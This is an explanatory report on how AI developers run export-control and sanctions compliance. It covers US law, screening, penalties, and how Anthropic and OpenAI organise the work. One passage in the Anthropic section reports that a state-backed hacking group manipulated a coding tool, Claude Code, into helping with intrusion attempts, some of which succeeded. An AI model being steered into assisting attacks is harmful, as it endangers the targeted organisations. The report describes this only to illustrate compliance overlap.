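# Export Control and Sanctions Compliance Programs at AI Developers

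## The rules and the parts of a compliance program

Trade compliance is the work a company does to obey export controls and economic sanctions. Export controls restrict what may leave a country, where it may go and what the recipients may do with it. Sanctions restrict whom a company may deal with. Banks, aircraft makers and chip manufacturers have long employed specialists in both. AI developers now do too, because they buy and move advanced chips, hire engineers from many countries, and sell model access to customers around the world, most of whom they never meet.

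Compliance specialists check names against government lists, work out which goods and information need a license, and stop illegal transactions. AI developers also have the newer and superficially similar task of keeping their models' dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. The two tasks overlapped in June 2026, when the US government applied export law directly to two models made by the developer Anthropic. How much existing compliance programs could help with the newer task depends on what they do, and the law shapes most of that. This section mostly covers US law because it binds most of the leading developers, though the European Union and China have their own export rules.

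### Two bodies of law

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists four facts that generally decide whether an export needs a license: the item's classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use.

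Classifying an item means finding its export control classification number (ECCN), a code on the US control list. Advanced AI chips mostly fall under 3A090. A company can usually ship one to a Canadian buyer without a license but needs a license to ship it to a buyer in China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restates that the company also needs a license when the buyer is elsewhere but its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Other license requirements, called end-use controls, apply whether or not an item is on the control list. They depend on what the item will be used for or who will use it, so an ordinary laptop needs a license if the exporter knows it is going into a missile program. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that may receive specified items only under license.

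Sanctions restrict dealings with particular parties. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers them against foreign governments, individuals, groups and entities, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Some programs cover whole territories, such as North Korea. Americans generally may not provide money, goods or services to a listed person, or to a company in which listed persons own a large enough share. The ban on services is important for AI developers because selling a chatbot subscription may breach sanctions if the subscriber is on a list or lives in an embargoed territory, even though the subscription involves no controlled item.

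Both regimes apply outside the United States. The EAR still cover American items when a foreign buyer resells them. *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* (OFAC, 2019), the agency's guide to building a sanctions program, is also addressed to foreign firms that do business with the United States or use US-origin goods or services.

### Exports in which nothing physical moves

The definition of an export in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", such as emailing a file abroad. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, a release to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen is treated as an export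 to Canada. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a machine runs and people cannot readily read.

BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines "release" broadly. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or learns of the technology in conversation or writing. Using a password or other access information to cause a release needs the same authorization as an export. A conversation at a whiteboard can therefore be an export, and so can opening a code repository to a new colleague, if the technology needs a license for that colleague's country. This is why trade compliance at a technology company involves the people who hire staff and manage computer permissions. US policy on whether the rules also cover model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, changed twice between 2025 and 2026.

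BIS has treated remote use more leniently. The law firm Wiley recounts the history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. It also held that a company hosting software on a US server exports nothing when foreigners use it remotely, so long as they cannot download the software and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. Developers sell most access to large models this way. The customer sends text and gets text back, and the model stays on the server. Serving an ordinary foreign customer therefore raised sanctions questions far more often than export questions.

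BIS narrowed the exception in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule applies to the chips and keeps, in narrower form, the older view that remote use is not in itself an export.

### Fault, knowledge and red flags

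A company can break these laws unintentionally, even if it was careful. The basic prohibition in BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement part of the EAR, does not mention the exporter's knowledge or intent, so shipping without a required license is a civil violation even if the mistake was honest. OFAC applies the same standard to sanctions. Good faith affects the size of the penalty and protects against criminal prosecution, which requires a willful act.

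Knowledge still matters in other ways. Many end-use controls apply only if the exporter knows of the forbidden use. It is also a separate violation to deal with an item while knowing that someone has exported it illegally or is about to. BIS defines knowledge more broadly than everyday usage, to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will occur. It infers that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning them.

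In practice the test depends on red flags, meaning circumstances that should make an exporter suspicious. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's know-your-customer guidance, says that an exporter who sees no red flags may generally rely on what the customer says without checking it. If the exporter does see one, it must ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination, then reassess everything it has learned. If the answers resolve the concern, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a license application. The exporter must not protect itself by avoiding information. For example, BIS would usually treat a policy of telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they plan to use a product as an aggravating factor.

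Some of the listed flags are almost absurd, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, but others describe real schemes fairly well. In August 2025, federal prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with exporting AI chips to China through a California company, ALX Solutions. According to Morrison Foerster, the company was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips. The complaint alleges that ALX named freight forwarders as the final recipients and took payment from firms that the paperwork did not list as recipients.

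Much of the BIS list of red flags concerns freight, such as odd routes, vague delivery dates, and the wrong packaging. A developer that sells access over an API (the connection through which a customer's software calls a model) sees none of these. The red flags that still apply are a customer that will not discuss its purpose, a customer with hardly any business history, and a new company whose senior managers also run a firm on the Entity List.

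BIS warns that what one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so a single email in a salesperson's inbox might be enough to establish it. This is less settled than the guidance suggests. Export Law Blog has pointed out that neither the definition of knowledge nor the list of violations addresses whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's, and BIS says that its guidance does not interpret the regulations. Companies' freedom to take a customer's word is also shrinking. The November 2026 rule calls for data centers, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on customers' direct and indirect owners.

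### Penalties

The government's online table, eCFR's *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, lists a maximum civil penalty of $374,474 for each violation of the export control statute and $377,700 for each violation of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most sanctions. Both 2025 figures remained in force in 2026. Agencies normally raise them each year, but a government shutdown kept statisticians from producing the price data for October 2025. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Vought (2026) told agencies to keep the old amounts.

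Penalties can exceed the fixed sums. Under both the sanctions regulations (text on CustomsMobile) and the export statute, the maximum is the fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay BIS $252 million for sending equipment through a South Korean subsidiary to a Chinese company on the Entity List. *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), a briefing by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, describes this as the statutory maximum and the second-largest standalone penalty in BIS history. Willful violations of either regime carry criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

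BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, and the Defense Department can suspend its right to government contracts. For a firm that depends on foreign customers or federal work, either action could cost more than a fine. David Peters, who heads export enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that companies too often treat the penalties as a cost of doing business, and he asked for higher maximum penalties. The think tank CSIS reported in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) that penalties were already rising while government training and outreach had slowed.

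### What regulators expect a program to contain

OFAC's 2019 framework lists five components. Management commitment means that senior leaders support and fund the program. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that OFAC looks for a dedicated sanctions officer, experienced staff and enough control functions to support them. Risk assessment means identifying which customers, products and locations could lead to a violation. Internal controls are the written procedures and software used to detect prohibited transactions, refer them to someone with authority and record them. Testing and auditing show whether those controls work, and training gives employees the knowledge they need to use them.

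The framework imposes no regulatory requirement and prescribes no particular control, according to a summary on Mondaq. After a violation, however, OFAC may reduce the penalty because the company had an adequate program, reduce it further if the program led to remedial action, and consider the program when deciding whether the case is "egregious". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell observed that the framework's five components closely mirror what US bank examiners require against money laundering. This similarity helps explain why compliance staff can move between banks and technology companies without much retraining.

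The fraud examiner Colin May breaks BIS's *Export Compliance Guidelines* down into eight elements. They overlap heavily with OFAC's, and the pairing below is approximate.

| OFAC's components | Nearest BIS elements |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | Management commitment |
| Risk assessment | Risk assessment |
| Internal controls | Export authorization; recordkeeping |
| Testing and auditing | Audits |
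| Training | Training |
| No separate component | Reporting violations; building and maintaining the program |

The main addition to a sanctions program is export authorization, which BIS divides into jurisdiction (which agency's rules cover the item), classification, licensing and screening. Much of a sanctions program can consist of comparing names with lists, but an export program also needs someone who understands the product well enough to classify it. For AI hardware, that person usually has to be an engineer or have ready access to one.

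### One customer, from sign-up to disclosure

Suppose a logistics-software firm in Kuala Lumpur signs up for an American developer's business service. Companies divide the work differently, but in one arrangement the sales team or an online form collects the firm's legal name, address, owners and intended use. Software then compares the names of the firm and its owners with the government lists and flags close matches, a step called restricted-party screening. A compliance analyst checks each flagged name against details such as birth dates or company registration numbers, and clears most of them as coincidences. If a match is real, the analyst refuses the account and passes the file to the developer's trade lawyer, who decides whether the law also requires the developer to freeze any money received and report it.

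This firm passes, and while it uses the service, the developer's engineers run the systems that check where its users connect from. Morrison Foerster recommends screening users' locations and logging who gained access, when and from where, partly because investigators may later ask for the logs.

Some months later, the firm asks for a private system on servers in its own building, which means an item will now cross a border. The account manager sends the request to the trade compliance team, where a classification specialist and a hardware engineer find that the servers contain advanced chips. The sale needs a license because the November 2026 rule added a license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, with an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States. The analyst also notices that the firm has a dozen employees and no data center, and that it doesn't want the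 developer to install the equipment.

The head of trade compliance puts the order on hold. Someone outside the sales department must have this authority, or the rest of the program is ineffective. The account manager goes back to the customer with questions, including whether the building has enough electrical power and cooling for the servers. If the answers make no sense, the head of trade compliance refuses the sale. If they make sense, the licensing manager applies to BIS, whose officials may approve the export, attach conditions or turn it down.

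BIS grants the license and the developer ships the servers. Six months later, a support engineer sees that they are connecting from Shenzhen and that a colleague mailed replacement parts there two weeks earlier. The developer stops support at once, because servicing an item it knows was exported illegally is a violation. The compliance team preserves the records and the general counsel opens an investigation. Because the developer itself exported the parts without a license, it has to decide whether to file a voluntary self-disclosure.

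Senior management must decide whether to disclose an apparent violation, since BIS does not recognise a disclosure that senior management has not knowingly authorised. The company should notify BIS as soon as possible and then has 180 days to deliver a full account. The notice earns credit only if it arrives before the government has learned of the matter from another source and begun to look into it. BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation as an aggravating factor. For minor violations, a company may send a short report once a quarter. Disclosure to BIS does not rule out prosecution, so the general counsel will probably also consider disclosing to the Justice Department. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the department's National Security Division now presumes that it will not prosecute companies that come forward to it, cooperate fully and fix the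 problem.

### The three lines

Auditors describe this division of labour as three lines. The first line runs the business and operates its controls, and it includes the account manager, the engineers who block connections, and the support engineer who noticed Shenzhen. The second line, which includes the trade compliance team and its lawyers, sets the standards and checks that the first line meets them. The third line is internal audit, whose staff had no part in the sale and report to the board of directors or its audit committee. They might review fifty cleared matches from last year's files to see whether the analysts had good reason to clear them.

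In trade compliance, first-line and second-line work often overlap because the work needs specialists and companies have few of them. An analyst who clears a match is operating a control, which is first-line work, but may sit in the second-line team that wrote the rules for clearing matches. Internal audit, if the company has it, is then the only group that reviews those decisions independently.

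### Compliance questions and risk questions

Everyone in the invented case was deciding, in one form or another, whether the transaction was permitted. The law sets the standard, and the answer is eventually yes or no. The analyst can write down the reasons, and an auditor can check them a year later. Assessing risk instead means estimating how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Two competent people may disagree about the estimate, and someone must still decide how much risk is too much.

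Trade restrictions do not always match the risk of misuse. Selling a chatbot subscription to a retired teacher in an embargoed territory may be illegal even if the teacher only wants recipes translated. A customer who is on no list, is based in a friendly country and has a valid company registration will pass every name check, but may want help making a pathogen spread more easily. The maximum civil fine also depends on the number of violations and the value of the transaction, not on the harm done. A cheap subscription sold to a prohibited customer therefore carries the same maximum fine whether the buyer used it to write poetry or to plan an attack.

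The term "risk assessment" can be misleading, because OFAC and BIS use it to mean assessing the risk that the company will break the rules. The knowledge standard is closer to an assessment of risk in the full sense, since it covers high probabilities and people are expected to act on suspicion. But it considers the probability of a forbidden use or recipient without considering how severe the consequences might be.

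Frontier safety frameworks are published policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from a developer's most capable models, meaning mass casualties or comparable damage caused by misuse of a model or by a model acting outside human control. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. A framework typically describes dangerous levels of capability, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, the tests that would detect them, and the safeguards the company promises to have in place before developing or deploying the model further. The companies set these thresholds themselves and largely judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one. By contrast, a trade compliance officer who cannot tell whether a rule applies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

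## How Anthropic and OpenAI organise trade compliance

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both employ trade compliance specialists but put them in different parts of the company. Most public information about this arrangement comes from job advertisements the companies ran in 2026. These show how managers intend the work to run, not how well anyone does it, and in some cases the company may not yet have hired anyone to do the job.

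### Anthropic's compliance department

Anthropic's Integrity and Compliance department handles trade compliance. Its Regulatory Programs group covers economic sanctions, US export controls and laws on AI. Anthropic's *Sanctions Compliance Lead* posting of September 2026 describes a senior job supporting the head of that group. The lead runs the sanctions program day to day, helps oversee the export controls program and stands in for the head of the group when necessary.

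The lead also agrees a "risk appetite" with senior managers, meaning how much risk they will accept. Someone has to decide how closely a customer's name must match a government list before the software flags it, how much checking a foreign reseller needs, and which countries the company should enter next. Each of these choices leaves some chance of a violation, and even an honest mistake counts as one.

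A sanctions and export controls compliance officer, a job Anthropic was advertising in June 2026, handles much of the detail. The officer writes the policies, sets the screening thresholds, and assesses the trade risk of new products, sales channels and countries. A large part of the job involves resellers and other partners. When another company builds Claude into its product, Anthropic may never learn who the final users are, so the officer advises on what checks the partner must make and what the contract should say about those checks.

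Both postings use the auditors' term "first-line teams", which the June posting lists as Operations, Product, Engineering, Go-to-Market (the sales side), Finance and Safeguards. The compliance group advises these teams, tests their trade controls and follows up on the findings.

Safeguards, the least expected name on that list, looks for misuse of Claude and acts against the accounts responsible. Under this design, it follows the compliance group's standards when a case involves sanctions. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's October 2026 filing for investors that shows how the two kinds of work can overlap. In September 2025, Anthropic concluded with "high confidence" that a hacking group backed by the Chinese state had manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, in attempts to break into roughly 30 targets. A few of the attempts succeeded. Safeguards would want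 to know how the hackers got the model to help and which accounts to close, while the sanctions lead would want to identify the hackers, because if one of them was on a US sanctions list, Anthropic had also provided a service to a prohibited party.

Anthropic has a separate job for interpreting the law. In its *Trade Compliance Counsel* posting, online in April 2026, it seeks a lawyer with at least 10 to 12 years' experience and offers $320,000 to $385,000 a year, compared with $270,000 to $345,000 for the sanctions lead. The counsel advises on sanctions, the EAR and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on military items. The counsel also works with Anthropic's national security lawyers where trade law overlaps with "broader security concerns relating to frontier AI", which is the closest any of the company's trade postings comes to mentioning the dangers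 of the models themselves. Anthropic wanted this person to "help build and mature" its sanctions and export programs, which suggests that it considered them unfinished two months before the government applied export law to its models.

All three jobs involve voluntary self-disclosure. The officer and the lawyers work out when the company should disclose, the lead directs the filing, and the counsel supports the investigation and handles contact with BIS and OFAC. Senior management must also approve the disclosure, so at least four people share a decision that the company may need to make quickly. The lead also directs blocking and reject reports, in which a company tells OFAC that it has frozen property or turned away a transaction.

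The sanctions lead reports on the state of the program to the Audit Committee, so the board can learn of problems. The design is weaker lower down, where the compliance officer sets the screening thresholds, decides the difficult cases that other teams escalate, and tests the controls those teams operate. Nobody in the group is well placed to judge whether the officer's own decisions were right. That would be a job for Internal Audit, but Anthropic mentions Internal Audit only as a partner in fixing problems already identified.

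### A changing remit for AI law

Anthropic has described the group's responsibility for AI law in different ways. Its *Sanctions & Regulatory Compliance Lead* posting, which had closed by July 2026, made one person responsible for both trade sanctions and programs "stemming from global AI Safety regulations". The June posting for the compliance officer describes the group's remit in nearly the same words and adds export controls. By September the wording was "global content and AI regulation", and the group's name no longer included "sanctions".

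"Content" probably refers to laws on online material, such as the European Union's Digital Services Act. Safety laws are still AI regulation, so the new wording doesn't show that Anthropic moved them to another department. The wording may have changed only because the list of laws grew or a different person wrote the advertisement.

The change in the lead's job is more informative. The earlier lead was to build compliance programs "for areas such as trade sanctions and artificial intelligence". The September lead, at the same salary, handles sanctions, supports export controls work, and deals with AI regulation only when standing in for the head of the group. Anthropic seems to have started with one job covering both sanctions and AI regulation, then split them as the work grew. Both subjects are still handled in the same department under the same manager, so specialists in one can easily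 learn from specialists in the other.

### OpenAI's lawyers and finance staff

OpenAI's lawyers handle sanctions policy, and its finance department does much of the daily work. According to OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, Sanctions and Trade Compliance* posting, online in June 2026, the sanctions program belongs to a team called Security Legal. The counsel sets the strategy, designs the screening process, writes the policies and escalation rules, manages outside vendors and reviews whether the controls still work. At Anthropic, a lawyer and a compliance department would split these duties.

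OpenAI's finance department carries out the checks. Its posting for a *Manager, Third-Party Risk Management (GTM)*, short for "go-to-market", describes a manager who runs know-your-customer (KYC) checks, screens for sanctions and investigates riskier customers more closely. The role also covers advertisers, suppliers and business partners, and follows each party from sign-up through later reviews to account closure. The manager searches news reports for signs of wrongdoing and connects the screening software to Salesforce, which stores customer records, and to Persona, an identity-checking service. A check built into the sales system can stop a contract before anyone signs it.

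This manager also supports investigations of fraud, suspicious activity and "customer misuse scenarios", so OpenAI's finance staff who know who a customer is can help when someone suspects that customer of misuse. Anthropic connects trade compliance and misuse work differently, by having the team that investigates misuse send sanctions questions to compliance. The OpenAI manager's job pays $162,000 to $180,000, a little over half of what the sanctions counsel earns, which suggests that the manager carries out policy more than sets it.

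OpenAI handles export controls in another part of Finance, a team called Tax and Trade. Its *Senior Manager, Export Controls* (2026) posting offers $297,000 to $330,000, the same as for its sanctions counsel. Anthropic sought one compliance officer to cover both sanctions and export controls. OpenAI's interest in hardware may explain the difference. The export manager's responsibilities include semiconductors, manufacturing and technology partnerships, and the company wants someone who can work credibly with its chip-design teams. Putting tax and export staff together also suits a business that moves equipment, since customs duties and export licenses often concern the same shipments.

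| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting sanctions law | Trade Compliance Counsel | Senior counsel in Security Legal |
| Setting screening standards | Integrity and Compliance | Senior counsel in Security Legal |
| Running customer checks | First-line teams and Regulatory Operations | Third-party risk staff in Finance |
| Classifying items for export | Integrity and Compliance, with the counsel | Tax and Trade, in Finance |
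| Testing sanctions controls | Integrity and Compliance | Senior counsel in Security Legal |
| Board committee named in the postings | Audit Committee | None |

OpenAI relies more on one lawyer, who writes the sanctions rules, advises on what the law means and reviews the results. This may produce quick and consistent answers, but it could also let a mistaken reading of the law pass through all three stages without a second specialist looking at it. OpenAI has a chief compliance officer, though none of the three postings describes that person's role in trade matters.

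Finance is separate from sales, so whoever checks a customer isn't also trying to close the deal. But there is still pressure to move quickly. OpenAI wants its risk manager to introduce controls "without slowing the business down", and Anthropic wants programs that let it move fast while meeting its obligations.

All three OpenAI postings list using AI in compliance work as a duty, and the export manager's duties include building systems in which AI agents handle some of that work. Anthropic's trade postings list no such duty. An agent could clear false matches much faster than an analyst, but the company would remain liable for any true match the agent cleared by mistake, and would need a record of the agent's reasons that an auditor could follow.

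### Technology control plans

OpenAI's export manager also runs technology control plans, which set out in writing how a company keeps controlled technology away from people who would need a license to see it. Companies need these plans mainly because the deemed-export rule applies to their own staff.

Suppose a supplier sends OpenAI the design files for an advanced chip. The export manager and a hardware engineer first classify the files and find that releasing them to a Chinese national would need a license. The manager then checks the citizenship and residency of everyone who will work with them. US citizens and permanent residents can start immediately. An engineer whose most recent citizenship is Canadian probably can too, but one whose most recent citizenship is Chinese must wait for a license or work on something else.

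Next, infrastructure staff set up an access-controlled research environment, a part of the company's computer systems that has its own storage and code repository and that only the approved engineers can enter. Software records who opens each file and blocks copying to the company's general systems. Each engineer attends a briefing and signs a statement accepting the rules, and the manager tracks who has done so. The plan also names the person who can approve or refuse exceptions, such as letting a consultant use the files for an afternoon.

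The details of this example are invented, but OpenAI lists most of its elements among the manager's duties, including briefings, signed acknowledgements, logging, access boundaries and the handling of exceptions. The manager also deals with suppliers' certifications and contract terms. If something goes wrong, a company that has logged which engineer opened which file, and when, can tell BIS exactly what it released. Without logs, it may have to assume that everyone with a password saw every file.

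OpenAI wants the manager to measure "access velocity", apparently how quickly researchers get into the systems they need. This speed affects compliance as well as convenience. An engineer who has waited three weeks for approval may ask a colleague to send the file in a chat message, which puts it outside the controlled environment, where nobody has checked the recipients' nationalities.

Both developers use similar tools to protect model weights from theft. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes encryption, detailed logs and a requirement that several people approve access to unreleased weights. Anthropic (2026) has published comparable plans, first set out in 2024, under which employees would get only temporary access and would have to justify it. Access under a technology control plan depends on nationality and licenses, so the nationality check would not screen out an American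 employee who planned to steal the weights. Under weight security, access depends on whether a person needs it and can be trusted with it.

### Who is responsible for catastrophic risk

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees catastrophic risk, a job separate from trade compliance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, requires this officer to carry out and interpret the policy and approve decisions to develop or release models. The officer also reviews major contracts and receives reports from employees who think the company has broken the policy.

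The main product of this work is a Risk Report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. Internal experts draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can proceed. They share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar dangers, the board and the trust must approve the report.

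Anthropic's policy mentions export law once, as a reason for removing information from the published version of a Risk Report. Anthropic also wants outside experts to review some reports, and it will withhold material from them only where the law prohibits sharing it or where sharing would endanger the company's legal rights. If a report contained controlled technology, trade lawyers might have to decide whether a foreign reviewer could read it, which would affect who gets to check the company's judgment about catastrophic risk.

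Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and that it handles legal duties, such as those under California's frontier AI law SB 53, in "separate compliance frameworks". The Regulatory Programs group covers AI regulation, so it probably contributes to those frameworks. If so, the department that screens customers against sanctions lists also helps the company comply with laws on catastrophic risk, while the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees commitments that go beyond the law. However, none of the four Anthropic postings mentions that officer, and the policy's governance section gives no role to Integrity and Compliance.

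The two sides could easily end up reviewing the same transaction. If Anthropic negotiated a large partnership to offer Claude through a foreign cloud company, trade specialists would check the partner's owners and the contract's export terms, and the Responsible Scaling Officer would check whether the deal was consistent with the safety policy. Neither the policy nor the postings require the reviewers to share their findings. The formal reporting lines meet only at the board, which hears about sanctions through its Audit Committee and about catastrophic risk from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

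Anthropic's safety policy has some features of a compliance program. Employees can report violations anonymously, the board gets quarterly updates on those reports, and an outside firm reviews the company's conduct about once a year. Like an audit of export records, the outside review examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Anthropic could therefore pass by following every step, even if it misjudged how dangerous a model was.

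OpenAI spreads responsibility across more people. Its *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025, gives oversight to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from several departments. The group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI (2026) describes this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Among other harms, it covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

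The research leadership below OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was disputed in August 2026. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) drew on a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, specialists in each danger work under senior safety staff, but the accounts differ on whether a separate Preparedness team still exists. Three months earlier, OpenAI had still listed a head of preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its governance framework.

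The same list includes the chief compliance officer and the general counsel, who may also propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process of making them. This is the closest thing to a link with trade compliance. The sanctions counsel also works in the legal department, so the general counsel presumably oversees both trade law and frontier safety law. The framework does not mention sanctions or export controls, and none of the three job postings mentions the Safety Advisory Group.

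### What Anthropic told investors about its controls

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. According to Zhou, Anthropic tells investors in the filing that its compliance measures have not always been effective, that it has voluntarily disclosed noncompliance, and that third parties have circumvented its controls.

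Companies list everything that might go wrong in this part of a filing, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so it usually deserves scepticism. These statements deserve more weight because they concern past events. US regulators have penalised companies for presenting a past problem as a mere possibility, so Anthropic's lawyers have good reason to be accurate here.

The admissions are hard to interpret because Zhou reports no dates, agencies or number of violations. "Noncompliance" could cover anything from a few subscriptions sold in an embargoed territory to a serious failure to get an export license. The disclosure is mildly reassuring, since someone at Anthropic must have found the problem and persuaded senior management to report it. The circumvention is more troubling for a business that sells access online, because a user who hides their location or borrows another person's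 identity can pass a name check even when it works as designed.

Zhou also describes the range of rules that compliance staff must now apply. Anthropic warns that its models may fall under the EAR and, in limited cases, under the arms regulations, and that some employees may need government authorization to see technology or source code inside the United States. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts giving certain data to suppliers, employees and investors with particular connections to China, and Anthropic may have to renegotiate contracts to comply. A supplier could therefore pass a sanctions check and still be barred from receiving the data it needs for its work.

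## Sanctions screening and the Microsoft settlement of 2023

Restricted-party screening starts with what a company knows about its customer. OFAC's main list, the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, usually provides many details to compare with that information. One entry in OFAC's *Iran-related Designations* (2026), an update of 23 November, gives a man's name in Latin and Arabic script, date and place of birth, nationality and national identity number. A person who opens an online account may have supplied only a name, an email address and a payment card, which makes it harder to tell a sanctioned person from someone else with the same name.

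### From a name to a decision

Screening software first puts names into a standard form. It strips accents and punctuation, treats "Ltd" and "Limited" as the same word, and allows for a surname that comes first. It also has to convert names from other scripts, and there is rarely one correct spelling. The same Arabic name can be spelled Yusuf, Yousef or Youssef in English, and a sanctions list may contain only one of these.

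For that reason the software also looks for near matches, a technique called fuzzy matching. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, the agency's free search page scores names from 0 to 100 using two algorithms. Soundex gives a word a code based on how its consonants sound, and Jaro-Winkler compares spellings. OFAC added a third algorithm in 2021.

Jaro-Winkler counts the letters that two names share in roughly the same positions. If names of a and b letters share m such letters in the same order, the first part of the score is J = (m/a + m/b + 1)/3. The second part adds (1 − J)/10 for each opening letter the names have in common, up to four. Yusuf and Yousef, two spellings of the same name, share four letters, so J is (4/5 + 4/6 + 1)/3, or about 0.82, and the common first letter raises the score to 0.84. Maria and Marta, which are different names, score 0.91. A company that flags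 only scores of 0.85 and above would therefore flag Maria and Marta as a match but miss Yusuf and Yousef.

The threshold is the score at which the software raises an alert. OFAC (2014) declined to recommend one and told users to rely on their own risk assessments. Thomson Reuters, which sells screening software, reports that most of its customers choose 80%. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm*, the documentation for a rival product, gives a default of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures aren't directly comparable because each product calculates its scores differently. OpenSanctions can lower a score when the birth date, country or company number does not match, while OFAC's tool applies fuzzy matching only to names. Poor matching can count against a company. According to the commentary *OFAC Lists FAQ 892*, OFAC treated "weak algorithms" as an aggravating factor in its case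 against Payoneer, a payments company.

Embargoes on whole territories need a different check, since most residents of Iran are not on any sanctions list. Companies look at the user's IP address, which gives a rough location for an internet connection, and may compare it with the billing address, telephone code and country of the payment card. A virtual private network can hide the user's real IP address. Location checks can also fail because of a company's own software. The online broker TradeStation had two layers of location blocking, but its software caused the second layer to check the wrong IP address, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). TradeStation served customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea for nearly a year. It paid $1,110,661 to settle 481 apparent violations, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026).

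If an analyst confirms an alert is a true match, the company must block, or freeze, any property in which the listed person has an interest. For example, it cannot simply refund a sanctioned customer's $500 of prepaid credit. When the law forbids a transaction but nobody involved is blocked, as with a subscription payment from an ordinary resident of Iran, the company usually rejects the payment instead. Willkie's *OFAC amends Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) notes that companies must now keep certain sanctions records for ten years, up from five.

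A company has to screen its existing accounts again whenever the sanctions list changes, because the list may now include a current customer. It also has to rescreen data from suppliers. In May 2021 Bank of America began using software that picked intermediary banks for cross-border payments from a vendor's directory. In March 2022 it learned that the directory included banks that OFAC had blocked after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), a post on a blog that follows OFAC's cases, lists this as one of four problems behind the bank's 475 apparent violations.

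### An illustration with ten million accounts

A hypothetical example shows why screening creates so much work. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people or companies on a sanctions list. Its software catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, producing 990 true alerts and 49,995 false ones. Only about 2% of the alerts are correct, even though the software is rarely wrong about an account, because unsanctioned accounts outnumber sanctioned ones by almost 10,000 to one.

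A developer that raises the screening threshold gets fewer alerts but misses more sanctioned people. In a hypothetical case, a high threshold catches 90% of sanctioned people and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, while a low threshold catches 99.9% and wrongly flags 2%.

| Threshold | True matches caught | True matches missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
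| High | 900 | 100 | about 5,000 | 15% |
| Middle | 990 | 10 | 49,995 | 2% |
| Low | 999 | 1 | 199,980 | 0.5% |

Lowering the setting from high to middle adds about 500 false alerts for each extra match, and lowering it from middle to low adds more than 16,000. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, the middle setting requires about 8,500 hours of work, or nearly five people for a year, and the low setting requires about nineteen people for a year.

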